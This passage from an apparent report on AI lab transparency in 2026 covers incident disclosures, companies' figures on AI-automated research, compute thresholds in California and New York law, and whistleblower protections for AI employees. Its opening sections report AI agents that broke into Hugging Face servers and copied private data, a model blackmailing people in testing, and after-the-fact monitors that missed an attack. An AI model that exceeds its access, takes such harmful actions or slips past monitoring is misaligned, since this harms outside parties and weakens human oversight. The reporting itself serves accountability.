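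| What harm? | None | Agents ran commands on 41 Hugging Face servers and copied private data and code | One organisation lost data; harmful software ran on 15 systems |
| What changed? | Stricter safeguards at release | Paused some training; stronger isolation and monitoring | Paused some tests and training; live monitoring; new rules for testing partners |

The words "during testing" answered the first question for Claude Opus 4, but they should not have reassured anyone about the 2026 cases. Hugging Face had to clean up its servers regardless of what OpenAI's staff had been trying to measure. A better question is whether anything outside the company was real.

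Frequencies are the easiest answers to misuse, as Anthropic's figures show. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. Seven runs in the later search of 481 million records is about one in 69 million, which makes the same behaviour look almost 3,000 times rarer, mostly because the second search included many records that had nothing to do with hacking. Yet when researchers gave Mythos 5 a simulated exercise that it could not solve within the rules, it took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models did so about 30% of the time. These percentages are much higher because they measure what the models tend to do once they are in such a situation, while the search figures reflect how seldom such situations arose.

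Seven hundred is a large number of OpenAI agents to have joined, but the figure would be easier to interpret if we also knew how many had the chance to join and did not. OpenAI did publish the reasoning of a few agents that refused. One wrote that the activity was "clearly unethical" and that it would not take part.

Anthropic answered the question about instructions best. It had told the models that they had no internet access, a claim that a model can find to be false, but had not told them to stay off the internet. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to phrase such limits as instructions and to check beforehand that a task can be solved. As Forlini points out, OpenAI's technical report left out the prompt its researchers had given the agents, so outsiders cannot judge how much the wording contributed to their behaviour. OpenAI did report that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure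 could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. Someone worried about using ChatGPT would want to know that, but it came out five weeks after the first statement.

The blackmail disclosure gave a complete account of the harm, since there was nobody to harm. Both July announcements gave early estimates that later grew, and readers should expect this whenever a company says its investigation is continuing. It also helps to check whose harm a company is describing. OpenAI said the events did not affect its customers' data, but agents had by then taken credentials and private data from Hugging Face.

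Companies often end such reports with a list of improvements, which outsiders can seldom test. OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face, but its staff had improved the monitoring with hindsight, and the next incident may look different. Anthropic published less flattering results from testing its new monitors on the old incidents. The monitors that block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably, but those that review records afterwards would still have missed the Mythos 5 attack, which Anthropic considers the most worrying of the four.

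## Companies publishing measurements of their own research

In addition to incident reports, OpenAI and Anthropic began in 2026 to publish figures about their ordinary work, mainly about how much of their research AI now does. Outsiders have few other ways to judge how close the companies are to recursive self-improvement. But the figures come from the companies' own researchers, and in several cases an AI model graded the results.

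### OpenAI's research agents

On 6 September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an "automated research intern". It defined this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's 18 November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimated how often coding agents finished research tasks without human help. The table gives two results, as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

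| Time a person would need | Finished without help, March 2026 | Finished without help, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also depended on the type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users.

OpenAI's researchers had given these tasks to agents in the course of their work, so the tasks were more realistic than a benchmark, and the company could not train a model on them in advance. But the average success rate also depends on which tasks researchers choose to hand over, and their choices change. If they had split their requests equally between monitoring and serving code, agents would have succeeded 52% of the time at the success rates above. If researchers then learned what agents were good at and made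 four in five requests about monitoring, the average would rise to 68% without any improvement in the agents. Handing over harder tasks can also lower the average, and OpenAI reported in September that its researchers were handing over longer and higher-level work. The doubling from 23% to 46% probably reflects real improvement, but how much is uncertain.

In the September report, OpenAI scored such tasks with an AI classifier that examined the sessions and judged whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI left out cases where the outcome was uncertain. If the November figures use the same method, their accuracy depends heavily on how many cases were left out. For example, if 30 of 100 tasks clearly succeed, 35 clearly fail and 35 are unclear, the published success rate would be 30 out of 65, or 46%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 30% to 65%.

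In September, OpenAI reported that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention. An "intern" that works under direction can therefore meet OpenAI's definition while failing most day-long tasks when it works alone. Someone who read only the September announcement could easily have imagined a more independent system.

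The success rates also leave out cost. In mid-August the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices, and by the November report this had risen to $2,400. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the heaviest users reached $23,000 a day. An outside laboratory with the same model but an ordinary budget could not work this way.

The rates also don't show how much faster research is going. OpenAI acknowledged this, noting that code is easy to count but hard to interpret. Each of its researchers was running more experiments, but the company had also acquired much more computing power. High-level planning was still a very small share of what the agents wrote. Some of the more persuasive evidence was that researchers posted fewer requests in an internal technical support channel, and that one team stopped holding its help sessions because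 attendance had fallen.

### Eight times as much code at Anthropic

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and the company's co-founder Jack Clark, reports that the typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day to the company's codebase in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. This is the most quoted figure of its kind. By May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code being added.

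Favaro and Clark call the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. A simple calculation shows how large the overstatement could be. Suppose coding was half of a researcher's job before AI, and the other half, such as deciding what to test, has not sped up. Economists often combine two such inputs by multiplying their square roots. Eight times as much code then yields √8, or about 2.8, times as much research output. If AI also writes twice as many lines as a person would for the same task, the real increase in code is fourfold and research output only doubles.

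Research also needs chips to run experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which progress in AI software is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. If labour becomes 2.8 times as productive and the chips stay the same, progress becomes 2.8^0.55, or about 1.8 times as fast. So a company could truthfully report eight times as much code while its research moves less than twice as fast, and a newspaper reader couldn't tell this from the "8x" figure.

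Anthropic also polled 130 people on its research teams in March 2026. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as with no AI. Favaro and Clark thought the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because METR had found that programmers overestimate how much AI helps them. METR (2026) also found that the company's summary of its earlier survey of 16 staff had counted a missing answer as a negative one.

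Between August and October 2026, METR spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, with access to internal data on unreleased models, staffing and computing power. It also interviewed roughly 15 employees. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR concluded Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models.

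By then Anthropic's staff were informally putting their own speedup at about 12 times. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, explains how this could fit with a mere doubling of overall progress (Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*):

1. Models improve because companies use more computing power and because researchers find better methods. If only the methods are speeding up, they have to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
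2. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to become four to nine times as productive, the square of two to three.
3. Researchers who move faster also use up the easy ideas faster, so keeping up the new pace takes still more. Cotra arrives at roughly ten times.

This suggests that the staff's figure is possible but does not confirm it. Cotra calls her estimate very uncertain, and each step depends on assumptions that outsiders cannot check. Her estimate does show why "12 times", "eight times" and "twice" can all describe the same company in the same year, so a headline writer who uses one of these figures needs to say what it multiplies.

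Favaro and Clark also tried to measure research judgement. Their team found 129 moments in real work sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. They showed Claude each session up to that point and asked what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, compared Claude's suggestion with the researcher's choice. It preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion 64% of the time, up from 51% for the company's best model of November 2025.

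Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the human had done badly, and stated clearly that this was not a fair contest. The judge preferred the models' suggestions 64% of the time at those moments, but only about 20% of the time at 127 others where the human's next step was already strong. If researchers' good and bad steps were equally common, the models would win roughly 42% of comparisons overall. A careful reader can work this out from the report, though it charts the 64% and gives the 20% in a footnote.

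### How useful is a 46% success rate?

OpenAI's 46% success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks depends on what counts as success. If an outside research group gave the same agents tasks from its own work, graded the results by hand against what it expects of its employees, and found none of them good enough, both findings could be correct.

The group in this example would have used a stricter standard for success. An agent that fixes a broken training job has succeeded once the job runs, and OpenAI's classifier can often detect whether it does. But an employer would send back a research note whose main finding was hard to find, even if the note contained no errors. The tasks would probably differ too, because OpenAI's researchers can choose jobs they think an agent might manage.

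An agent can also be useful even if it fails more often than it succeeds. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, the agent gets it right 46% of the time, and the researcher does it by hand whenever the agent fails. If checking the agent's work takes 15 minutes, the average time falls to just under 1.9 hours. If checking takes two hours, the average rises to about 3.6 hours. The agent saves time only when checking takes less than about 83 minutes. This is a good reason to expect large gains in work that a computer can verify and small or negative gains in work that a person must check carefully.

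The companies' figures also call for caution because they rely on AI judges. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success, and Anthropic used Claude to judge both its coding sessions and the contest over next steps. If those judges are too generous to AI's work, the figures are too high. Anthropic's footnote offers some reassurance, since its judge readily preferred a human's step when that step was strong. The best remedy would be to have people grade a random sample of the same sessions and publish how often they agreed with the AI.

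### A mistaken belief about training compute

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), published data on the company's models going back to 2023 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He also disclosed that public estimates of the computing power used to train the models had typically been too high, though Anthropic's staff could look up the actual figures. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

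Analysts estimate this number by multiplying the number of chips by their speed, the share of that speed actually used and the length of the training run. If a company trains a model on 50,000 chips for 90 days, and each chip runs at 40% of its maximum 10^15 operations a second, the total is about 1.6 × 10^26 operations. If the company used half the chips for half the time, the total is a quarter as large, about 4 × 10^25. Both estimates could look reasonable to an outsider, but they fall on opposite sides of the threshold in California's law.

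Outsiders relied on estimates of computing power because they had little else. For years, models trained with more computing power had generally been better, and chip purchases and data centres are hard to hide. But a company's total stock of chips reveals little about any single model, because companies also use their chips to run experiments, produce training data and serve customers. One outside estimate for Mythos, of around 10^27 operations, started from Anthropic's overall chip supply.

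Kaplan attributes the error to better methods having recently contributed more than computing power to the growth in models' abilities. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of the post, Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without any single training run exceeding 10^26 operations.

Kaplan's statement does not refute the estimate for Mythos. In a reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that "most" allows for exceptions among the largest models. Nesov thought Mythos and Fable, and probably Opus 5.5, might still have used more. An auditor could settle the question quickly, and so could Anthropic by publishing a figure for each model.

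### What this means for rules based on compute

New York's RAISE Act uses the same 10^26 threshold as California's SB 53. If most of a leading company's models fall below it, both laws miss much of what they were written to cover. A company that has trained one model above the threshold remains a frontier developer, so it would still need a safety framework. But California requires a report at release only for frontier models, so Anthropic may have had no legal duty to publish system cards for many of the Claude models it released in 2026.

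机器之心 notes that Anthropic has called since June for a computing threshold of 10^25 for large developers. That would cover more models today, but if methods keep improving, companies will eventually build equally capable models with a tenth of the computing power, and legislators will face the same problem again.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed setting limits using pretraining loss instead, which measures how poorly a model predicts text before the later stages of training (lower is better). In response, Kaplan objected that loss misses everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. The table shows the problem, using OpenAI's own loss figures and Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, both as given by 机器之心.

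| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A rule that stopped companies when a model's loss reached 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Companies could also make their loss look worse at almost no cost, because customers don't pay for low loss. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and combine it with tests of the finished model and measures of how much research AI is doing.

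Compute could still be useful to regulators if they looked at a whole company rather than a single training run. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration to AI. Tadepalli argues that the share is below half after counting the extra chips a company would buy to keep its faster researchers busy. If that is right, limits on research computing would still slow progress. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log all their computing work and publish how much goes to making models more capable. In its example, that share falls from 66% to 20% when a company deliberately slows down.

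OpenAI's September report contains a small piece of evidence for looking at all of a company's models together rather than one at a time. On 7 August, the company restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. In the following week, the chips assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59% in the training work it analysed. The restriction mostly moved chips to other models, whose increased use made up about 85% of the drop.

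### Who chooses what to publish

In all of these cases the company decided what to measure, when to publish and what to leave out. Those choices could bias the figures in either direction. An executive could have reasons to exaggerate rapid progress, because it impresses investors and supports the company's own warnings. The executive could also have reasons to play it down, because it alarms legislators.

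Anthropic gave METR unusual access but kept the right to remove any non-public information from what METR wrote. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers speed up. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say where they depended on removed material. Readers therefore know what METR concluded from that evidence but cannot judge whether it was right.

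Which models a company reports on matters as much as which evidence it reports. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that someone who looks only at released models could see a single jump with Mythos and otherwise steady progress. The acceleration becomes clear once unreleased models are included. Until Anthropic allowed those models' scores to be published, outsiders who doubted the acceleration were reasoning well from incomplete data.

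Outside reviewers can also reach a more worrying conclusion than the company did. Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low in its August risk report, and METR agreed. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold in July.

Findings about lost jobs, unlike figures about research speed, do not flatter the company that publishes them. Wired reported in December 2025 that the economist Tom Cunningham had left OpenAI's economic research team after telling colleagues that the team was torn between rigorous analysis and acting as the company's advocacy arm. People familiar with the matter said OpenAI had become reluctant to publish work showing AI's economic effects in a bad light. OpenAI replied that it had hired a chief economist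 and broadened the team's work, which covered disruption as well as benefits. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, had told staff that the company should not avoid hard subjects, but that it was also expected to take responsibility for outcomes because it puts AI into the world.

Cunningham's account is first-hand, but it is a judgement about motives, and outsiders cannot read the papers that would test it. OpenAI did publish a 25% success rate a year later, but that does not settle the matter, because a weak result in one kind of coding threatens the business much less than a forecast of unemployment. A company that wanted to answer the charge could announce each study before it knew the result, then later list the studies it had dropped and explain why.

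Both companies accept that they should not have the only say. OpenAI wants the law to require AI companies to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three standard measures: how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee its agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to its own risk staff's. How much this helps the public will depend on whether Anthropic can remove the evaluators' evidence, as it removed METR's. Mowshowitz would have Congress subpoena the full METR report. Legislators could then read the missing evidence, but they might have good reason to keep some of it from Anthropic's competitors, which would mean keeping it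 from the public too.

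## What employees are allowed to say

If a company leaves a worrying result out of its reports, its employees may be the only people who can tell the public. Their contracts, whistleblower law and the company's rules about talking to journalists affect whether they do. Employees have gained some freedom since 2024, but the law still gives much more protection to someone who warns a government official than to someone who warns the public.

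### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024, Vox reporter Kelsey Piper revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company. Signers could not mention that the agreement existed, and anyone who refused to sign could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, put nearly $2 million at risk by refusing to sign, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. They write that OpenAI backed down because of the press coverage, since the law offered him little protection.

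Sam Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the clause that would allow it. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI wide powers over former employees' equity. Within a week of Vox's first article, OpenAI told former employees that they would keep their vested equity. It also released them from their promise not to criticise the company, unless the company had made the same promise to them.

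Because the agreement was secret, it misled the public as well as restraining the staff. Someone who read a departing researcher's friendly farewell in 2023 could not tell whether the researcher was content or had signed the agreement.

Anthropic had used milder terms. In July 2024 one of its co-founders acknowledged the company had routinely put non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements and in employment contracts outside the United States. It had never tied them to vested equity, so a departing employee who refused to sign gave up severance pay at most. The co-founder said that Anthropic had been removing the clauses since June, that people who had signed them were free to say so, and that the company would not enforce them against anyone who raised safety concerns.

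### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of the 13 worked or had worked at OpenAI. Six signed anonymously, including four who still worked at OpenAI.

They wrote that AI companies held substantial non-public information about what their systems could do, how well the safeguards worked and how likely various harms were. The companies had only weak duties to share this with governments and no duty to share it with anyone else. That left employees as one of the few checks on the companies, but broad confidentiality agreements, the letter complained, "block us from voicing our concerns". The signatories asked companies to make four commitments:

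- The company would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested equity.
- It would give current and former employees a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
- It would let them raise concerns in public too, as long as they protected trade secrets.
- It would not retaliate against anyone who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

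According to LawAI, a think tank that studies AI and the law, the signatories objected that ordinary whistleblower protections "focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. Unlike an accountant who finds a false invoice, a researcher in 2024 who thought a new model might escape its makers' control usually could not name a law the company had broken.

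Companies have gone furthest towards the first commitment. OpenAI and Anthropic changed their contracts, and Anthropic promised in its October 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy that non-disparagement clauses would not stop anyone from publicly raising safety concerns. The second has come about partly through a California law that now requires the largest developers to run an anonymous channel, though reports go only to the company itself. The fourth asked for the most, and in July 2026 AIWI (2026), a nonprofit founded by Koch that supports AI whistleblowers, was still asking Congress to protect public disclosure when other channels had failed or were futile, or when the danger was imminent and serious.

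An internal channel helps only if employees know about it and trust it. In July 2025 a coalition of whistleblower and AI safety groups asked six companies to publish their whistleblowing policies and then to report how many concerns employees raised and what happened to those concerns. Only OpenAI had published its policy, after the dispute over its exit agreements. The campaigners pointed out that three-quarters of people who win US government awards for reporting securities fraud had first tried to solve the problem inside their companies.

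They also quoted employees of AI companies. One found it uncomfortable to ask about the procedure, which a published policy would make unnecessary. Another expected a report to bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". A few quotations collected by an advocacy group cannot show how common these worries are, which is a good argument for the figures the campaign requested.

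### Reasons for confidentiality

Companies have good reasons to keep some information private, such as training methods that rivals could copy and security details that attackers could use. Some safety researchers favour more secrecy than their employers do, because an idea for making a model safer may also help someone build a more powerful one.

Confidentiality can also make people more honest with their colleagues. A researcher may write a blunt memo arguing that the company's tests are inadequate and naming the colleague whose test is worst. If the researcher expects a newspaper to publish the memo, they will probably write something vaguer or make a phone call that leaves no record, and managers will lose a warning they needed.

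These reasons apply much more to facts and documents than to opinions. A rival or hacker can't use the statement "I think my employer is moving too fast." A confidentiality agreement can protect a training method while leaving an engineer free to say this. Adding a non-disparagement agreement would forbid the criticism without protecting the method any further. The Right to Warn letter largely accepted this distinction between opinions and confidential information. Its signatories agreed to protect trade secrets and to raise concerns first through an adequate anonymous process, if the company had one.

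### What California law protects

California already protected any employee who reported a violation of the law to a government agency or to someone in the company with authority to deal with it. SB 53, which requires AI companies to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, extends this protection to reports of dangers that may be legal. The extension applies only to "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.

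Under SB 53, a covered employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. As with incident reports, the threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* finds this threshold unusually high and hard to apply. New York's whistleblower law covers significant harm to even one person, while SB 53 seems to treat a risk of 49 deaths as too small to report. Hundreds of deaths in separate incidents might not count either, and a cyberattack of any size would not count if a person told the model to carry it out. Employees would have to make these distinctions about risks that nobody can measure well, and LawAI worries that many would keep quiet.

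It is unclear who counts as a covered employee. Courts could read the phrase broadly enough to include anyone who works on information security, because model theft can be a critical safety incident. A narrower reading might include only the few people on a safety team who deal with catastrophic risks. Neither reading protects contractors, although companies often hire them to look for dangerous behaviour in models.

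The employer must also count as a frontier developer. In January 2026, LawAI knew of only two from public information, OpenAI and xAI. After Kaplan disclosed that most of the year's Claude models fell below the law's computing threshold, an Anthropic employee could reasonably have wondered whether the law covered Anthropic. One model above the threshold would be enough, but the employee might need confidential training records to find out whether there was one.

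SB 53 is more useful to employees who think their company has broken SB 53 itself. Any employee can report that, covered or not. A company could break the law by failing to report an incident, breaking a commitment in its safety framework or, if it is one of the largest companies, making a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk. LawAI notes that employees can for the first time correct their company's statements about its safety framework and incidents, though only to the authorities. Covered employees' reports are exempt from public-records requests. From 2027 the attorney general will publish an anonymised yearly summary, so the public may learn that staff disputed some companies' statements, but not which statements or companies.

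A covered employee who claims that a company punished them for a protected report has to show only that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by the much higher standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have taken the same action without the report. Courts can also order the company to stop the retaliation while the case continues.

This rule matters because motives are hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, weeks after the executive objected to a risky product launch and raised child-safety concerns. OpenAI said that the dismissal was unrelated to those objections and that the executive had discriminated against a male employee, which the executive denies. Outsiders cannot tell who is right. Even SB 53's rule might not have helped, because a product that harmed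 children one at a time would not meet the law's definition of a catastrophic risk.

The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, or 0.002% of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year. A lawsuit by the employee is a greater financial risk to the company because it can bring damages and legal fees.

Earlier drafts of the bill gave employees more whistleblower protection. The San Francisco Public Press found that opponents had objected strongly to those provisions and that legislators then edited them heavily. When the newspaper asked about the late amendments, Senator Wiener could not recall the details, and a spokesperson declined to name the people and organisations involved.

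### An engineer with a lawful worry

Suppose an engineer works in San Francisco for a large AI company that SB 53 covers. The company has begun letting an unreleased model rewrite the code that trains its successor, and people check only some of the changes. No law forbids this. The engineer fears that the model could plant a flaw that helps the successor escape the company's control, and wants to tell someone.

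| Whom the engineer tells | A lawful but catastrophic danger, if the engineer is a covered employee | A suspected violation of the law, for any employee |
|---|---|---|
| A manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate | Protected | Protected |
| The company's anonymous channel | Protected, with reasonable cause | Probably protected, if the company lets all staff use it |
| California's attorney general | Protected | Protected |
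| A federal authority | Protected, but the term may not include members of Congress | Protected |
| The Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports | Not protected by SB 53 | Protected |
| An outside researcher, a journalist or the public | No explicit protection | No explicit protection |

The engineer first has to work out whether they are a covered employee under SB 53. Someone who maintains training software may not be "responsible for" the risk of incidents, even if they understand it better than the safety team does. If they are not covered, SB 53 does not protect them when they warn about a danger that breaks no law, even if they only tell their own manager.

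The engineer could then read the company's published safety framework. If the company promised there that people would review every change to the training system, it has broken its own framework and therefore the law. The right-hand column now applies, and the engineer can report the violation to any government agency. The danger is the same as before, but the engineer's protection depends on what the company chose to promise, so employees have less to report at a company that promises less.

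If the engineer is a covered employee, the anonymous channel is a sensible first step. The company must send monthly updates on what it is doing about the concern, and must share the reports with its officers and directors every quarter, except any whom the report accuses. But the engineer may not stay anonymous. LawAI points out that SB 53 does not explicitly stop a company from trying to identify who wrote a report, and the writer may be one of only a few people who knew about the problem. If the company identifies the engineer and retaliates, they need to show reasonable cause to win a case, which is harder than showing the good faith required to use the channel.

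The attorney general may not be able to do much with a report either, because the office has no clear mandate to step in when a company has broken no law. An engineer who still thinks the danger is serious might then want to tell the public, but SB 53 does not explicitly protect that. The engineer could still argue publicly for a law on internal use without revealing anything confidential. California separately forbids employers to control their employees' political activities, which may protect this advocacy, but the public would hear the engineer's opinion without the facts behind it.

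### Proposals in Congress

Senator Chuck Grassley and five co-sponsors, three of them Democrats, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025) in May 2025. One co-sponsor, Chris Coons, said he was concerned about how much more technology companies know about the risks of their products than regulators, researchers and the public do (Senator Coons's office, 2025). In June 2026 Grassley and Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The draft Great American AI Act also contains whistleblower protections.

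Grassley's bill would help the engineer because it would protect employees whatever their job and cover reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, with no minimum number of deaths. Federal law has used that standard for government employees for decades. The defence amendment would extend the protection to contractors.

Sayidali and colleagues think it is unclear whether current law would have protected an OpenAI employee who warned the government about the risk of a break-in like the one at Hugging Face. Grassley's bill would have given that employee a much stronger case.

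They support the proposals but want Congress to close three gaps. One is that the bills would stop a company from enforcing a secrecy agreement against a whistleblower but would not punish it for writing one. Employees who don't know that an agreement is unenforceable will still obey it, as a government audit found in March 2026. In securities law, Rule 21F-17 already lets the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) penalise a company merely for imposing an agreement that would hinder reports to the regulator, and one such case ended in an $18 million penalty.

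The second gap is that outside researchers who test models without pay would get no protection. A company can close their accounts if they find something embarrassing. The third gap concerns employees' shares, which OpenAI used as leverage in 2024. Staff at private AI companies hold much of their wealth in shares that they can usually sell only when the company arranges a sale. The bills do not make clear whether taking those shares away counts as retaliation, and a court might decide that their value is too speculative to compensate. Sayidali and colleagues say that adding one sentence to the bills would fix this.

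None of these proposals would pay whistleblowers. The National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act* adds that AI employees can sometimes use existing securities protections instead, if their company breaks securities law when marketing its technology or seeking investors. An employee who knows that a prospectus conceals a serious incident may therefore be safer, and could earn a reward, while a colleague who thinks the next model is dangerous has a much weaker claim.

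### Interviews, share sales and careers

Employees who want to speak publicly are more likely to need permission from the communications department than a whistleblower lawyer. In a 2025 online discussion, a Google DeepMind safety researcher said that large companies usually let employees talk to journalists or appear on podcasts if they trust them to avoid remarks that could become a damaging headline. Communications staff often require the right to edit a podcast before its release, and the host has a reason to agree because they may want to interview other people from the same company.

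An employee who breaks the rules may get no more interviews. The researcher thought that one blunt tweet would probably go unpunished, and that only repeated appearances against explicit instructions might lead to dismissal. Staff also adjust their vocabulary. They may say that a model could "self-exfiltrate" rather than that it could escape the data centre, because the technical word is harder to turn into an alarming headline, though it is also harder for the audience to understand.

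Selection can distort what the public hears even if nobody lies. Suppose a company has 100 safety researchers, 40 of whom would like the whole industry to stop, and its press office approves ten interviews, all with people it trusts not to say so. The audience then hears from ten sincere experts, none of whom calls for a stop. The DeepMind researcher admitted that people might draw some wrong conclusions if they took a recent podcast appearance as a full account of the researcher's views, and advised listeners to assume that anyone representing a large company is holding something back.

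Employees can also speak in a personal capacity. That makes clear that the opinion is theirs and not their employer's, but a headline will probably mention the company anyway.

A stock-market listing, such as the one Anthropic began preparing in 2026, gives lawyers another reason to ask employees to stay quiet. American law restricts how a company may promote its shares before investors have the official prospectus, and regulators can treat an enthusiastic interview as an illegal offer. The simplest precaution is to tell all staff to get approval before speaking publicly. A warning about a dangerous model would hardly promote the shares, but an engineer who is unsure of the rules may still stay quiet to avoid delaying a share sale that colleagues have waited years for.

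Employees also face personal risks. LawAI notes that both spouses often work in AI in the San Francisco area, and SB 53 does not protect a whistleblower's family. A researcher who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind recalled "a vague miasma of fear" about speaking publicly, but in retrospect could not identify much that had been worth fearing. For a time, the researcher hardly cared whether they stayed at OpenAI or left, but they were still afraid of doing anything that might get them fired. Better legal protection would do little to reduce this kind of fear.

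### The 2025 debate over public statements

That discussion took place on LessWrong, an online forum that many AI safety researchers read. Two writers had addressed people who join AI companies to make them safer but privately believe that the race to build more capable AI could well kill or disempower humanity. The writers argued that these people should say publicly that they would prefer a ban, even if they stay in their jobs, and should press their companies to promise not to retaliate. They also argued that other people worried about AI should be sceptical of anyone who joins an AI company and stays silent.

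Their main argument was about coordination, which they compared to a stag hunt in game theory. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if they all take part, but each can catch a rabbit alone. They would all rather have the stag, but a hunter who doubts that the others will take part will chase a rabbit, and if everyone has the same doubt, they all end up with rabbits. If many researchers would support a ban provided others did, their silence keeps each of them from finding out. A public statement is more believable because the speaker gives something up to make it, and it makes speaking a little easier for the next person.

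They also worried about how staying silent affects the employee. Someone who joins a company to change it may give up a little independence at a time, until their only remaining reason to stay is the belief that a replacement would be worse.

The DeepMind researcher declined to make such a statement and gave several reasons. A ban seemed politically unrealistic, so arguing for other policies would be more useful. One more employee's statement would probably go unnoticed, since famous scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton were already saying similar things. If people did notice, senior managers might start to see safety researchers as "radical troublemakers" and stop listening when it mattered. An internal memo could change minds at the company with less risk. The researcher also pointed out that someone might stay silent because they disagreed, rather than because they were corrupt.

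A critic of the companies replied that politicians notice when the people building AI never ask anyone to stop them. "There is a lot of risk" can sound like a request for more safety funding, unlike "please stop all of us, including me." The critic thought that even 12 respected people at one company could change what their colleagues felt able to say, and that a statement could inform the public about the danger even if no ban followed. The DeepMind researcher doubted that more than 50 company employees, out of thousands, would ever join.

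Several employees replied with their own views. One at OpenAI called it "really bad" to race towards superintelligence before anyone knows how to make it safe, and wished that companies could coordinate to avoid it. A colleague opposed any ban or pause but supported the first employee's right to speak. Someone who worked on making Anthropic's models more capable wrote that a worldwide halt lasting decades would be a substantial improvement, and later said they were about 70% confident of this. They did not feel that saying such things inside the company had harmed them. A researcher who had signed a public call for a pause in 2023 now thought the letter had been premature, and feared that early appeals would use up support that a later one might need.

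These answers show that at least some staff could speak openly and that they disagreed. They are weaker evidence of how free employees are to address the general public, because a press office is unlikely to object to a comment on a specialist forum. The people who replied were also probably more comfortable speaking than those who read the post and did not reply.

The DeepMind researcher's argument from influence is hard for outsiders to judge because quiet persuasion leaves few public traces even when it works. A researcher who relies on it could make it easier to check by writing down what they hope to change within a year and telling someone outside the company whether it happened. The case for speaking publicly also has a weakness. One commenter warned that if safety researchers came to expect such statements of one another, peer pressure would push some of them to say more than they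 believed, and legislators could no longer assume that the people on a long list of names had reached the same view independently.

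## The Pacing the Frontier letter

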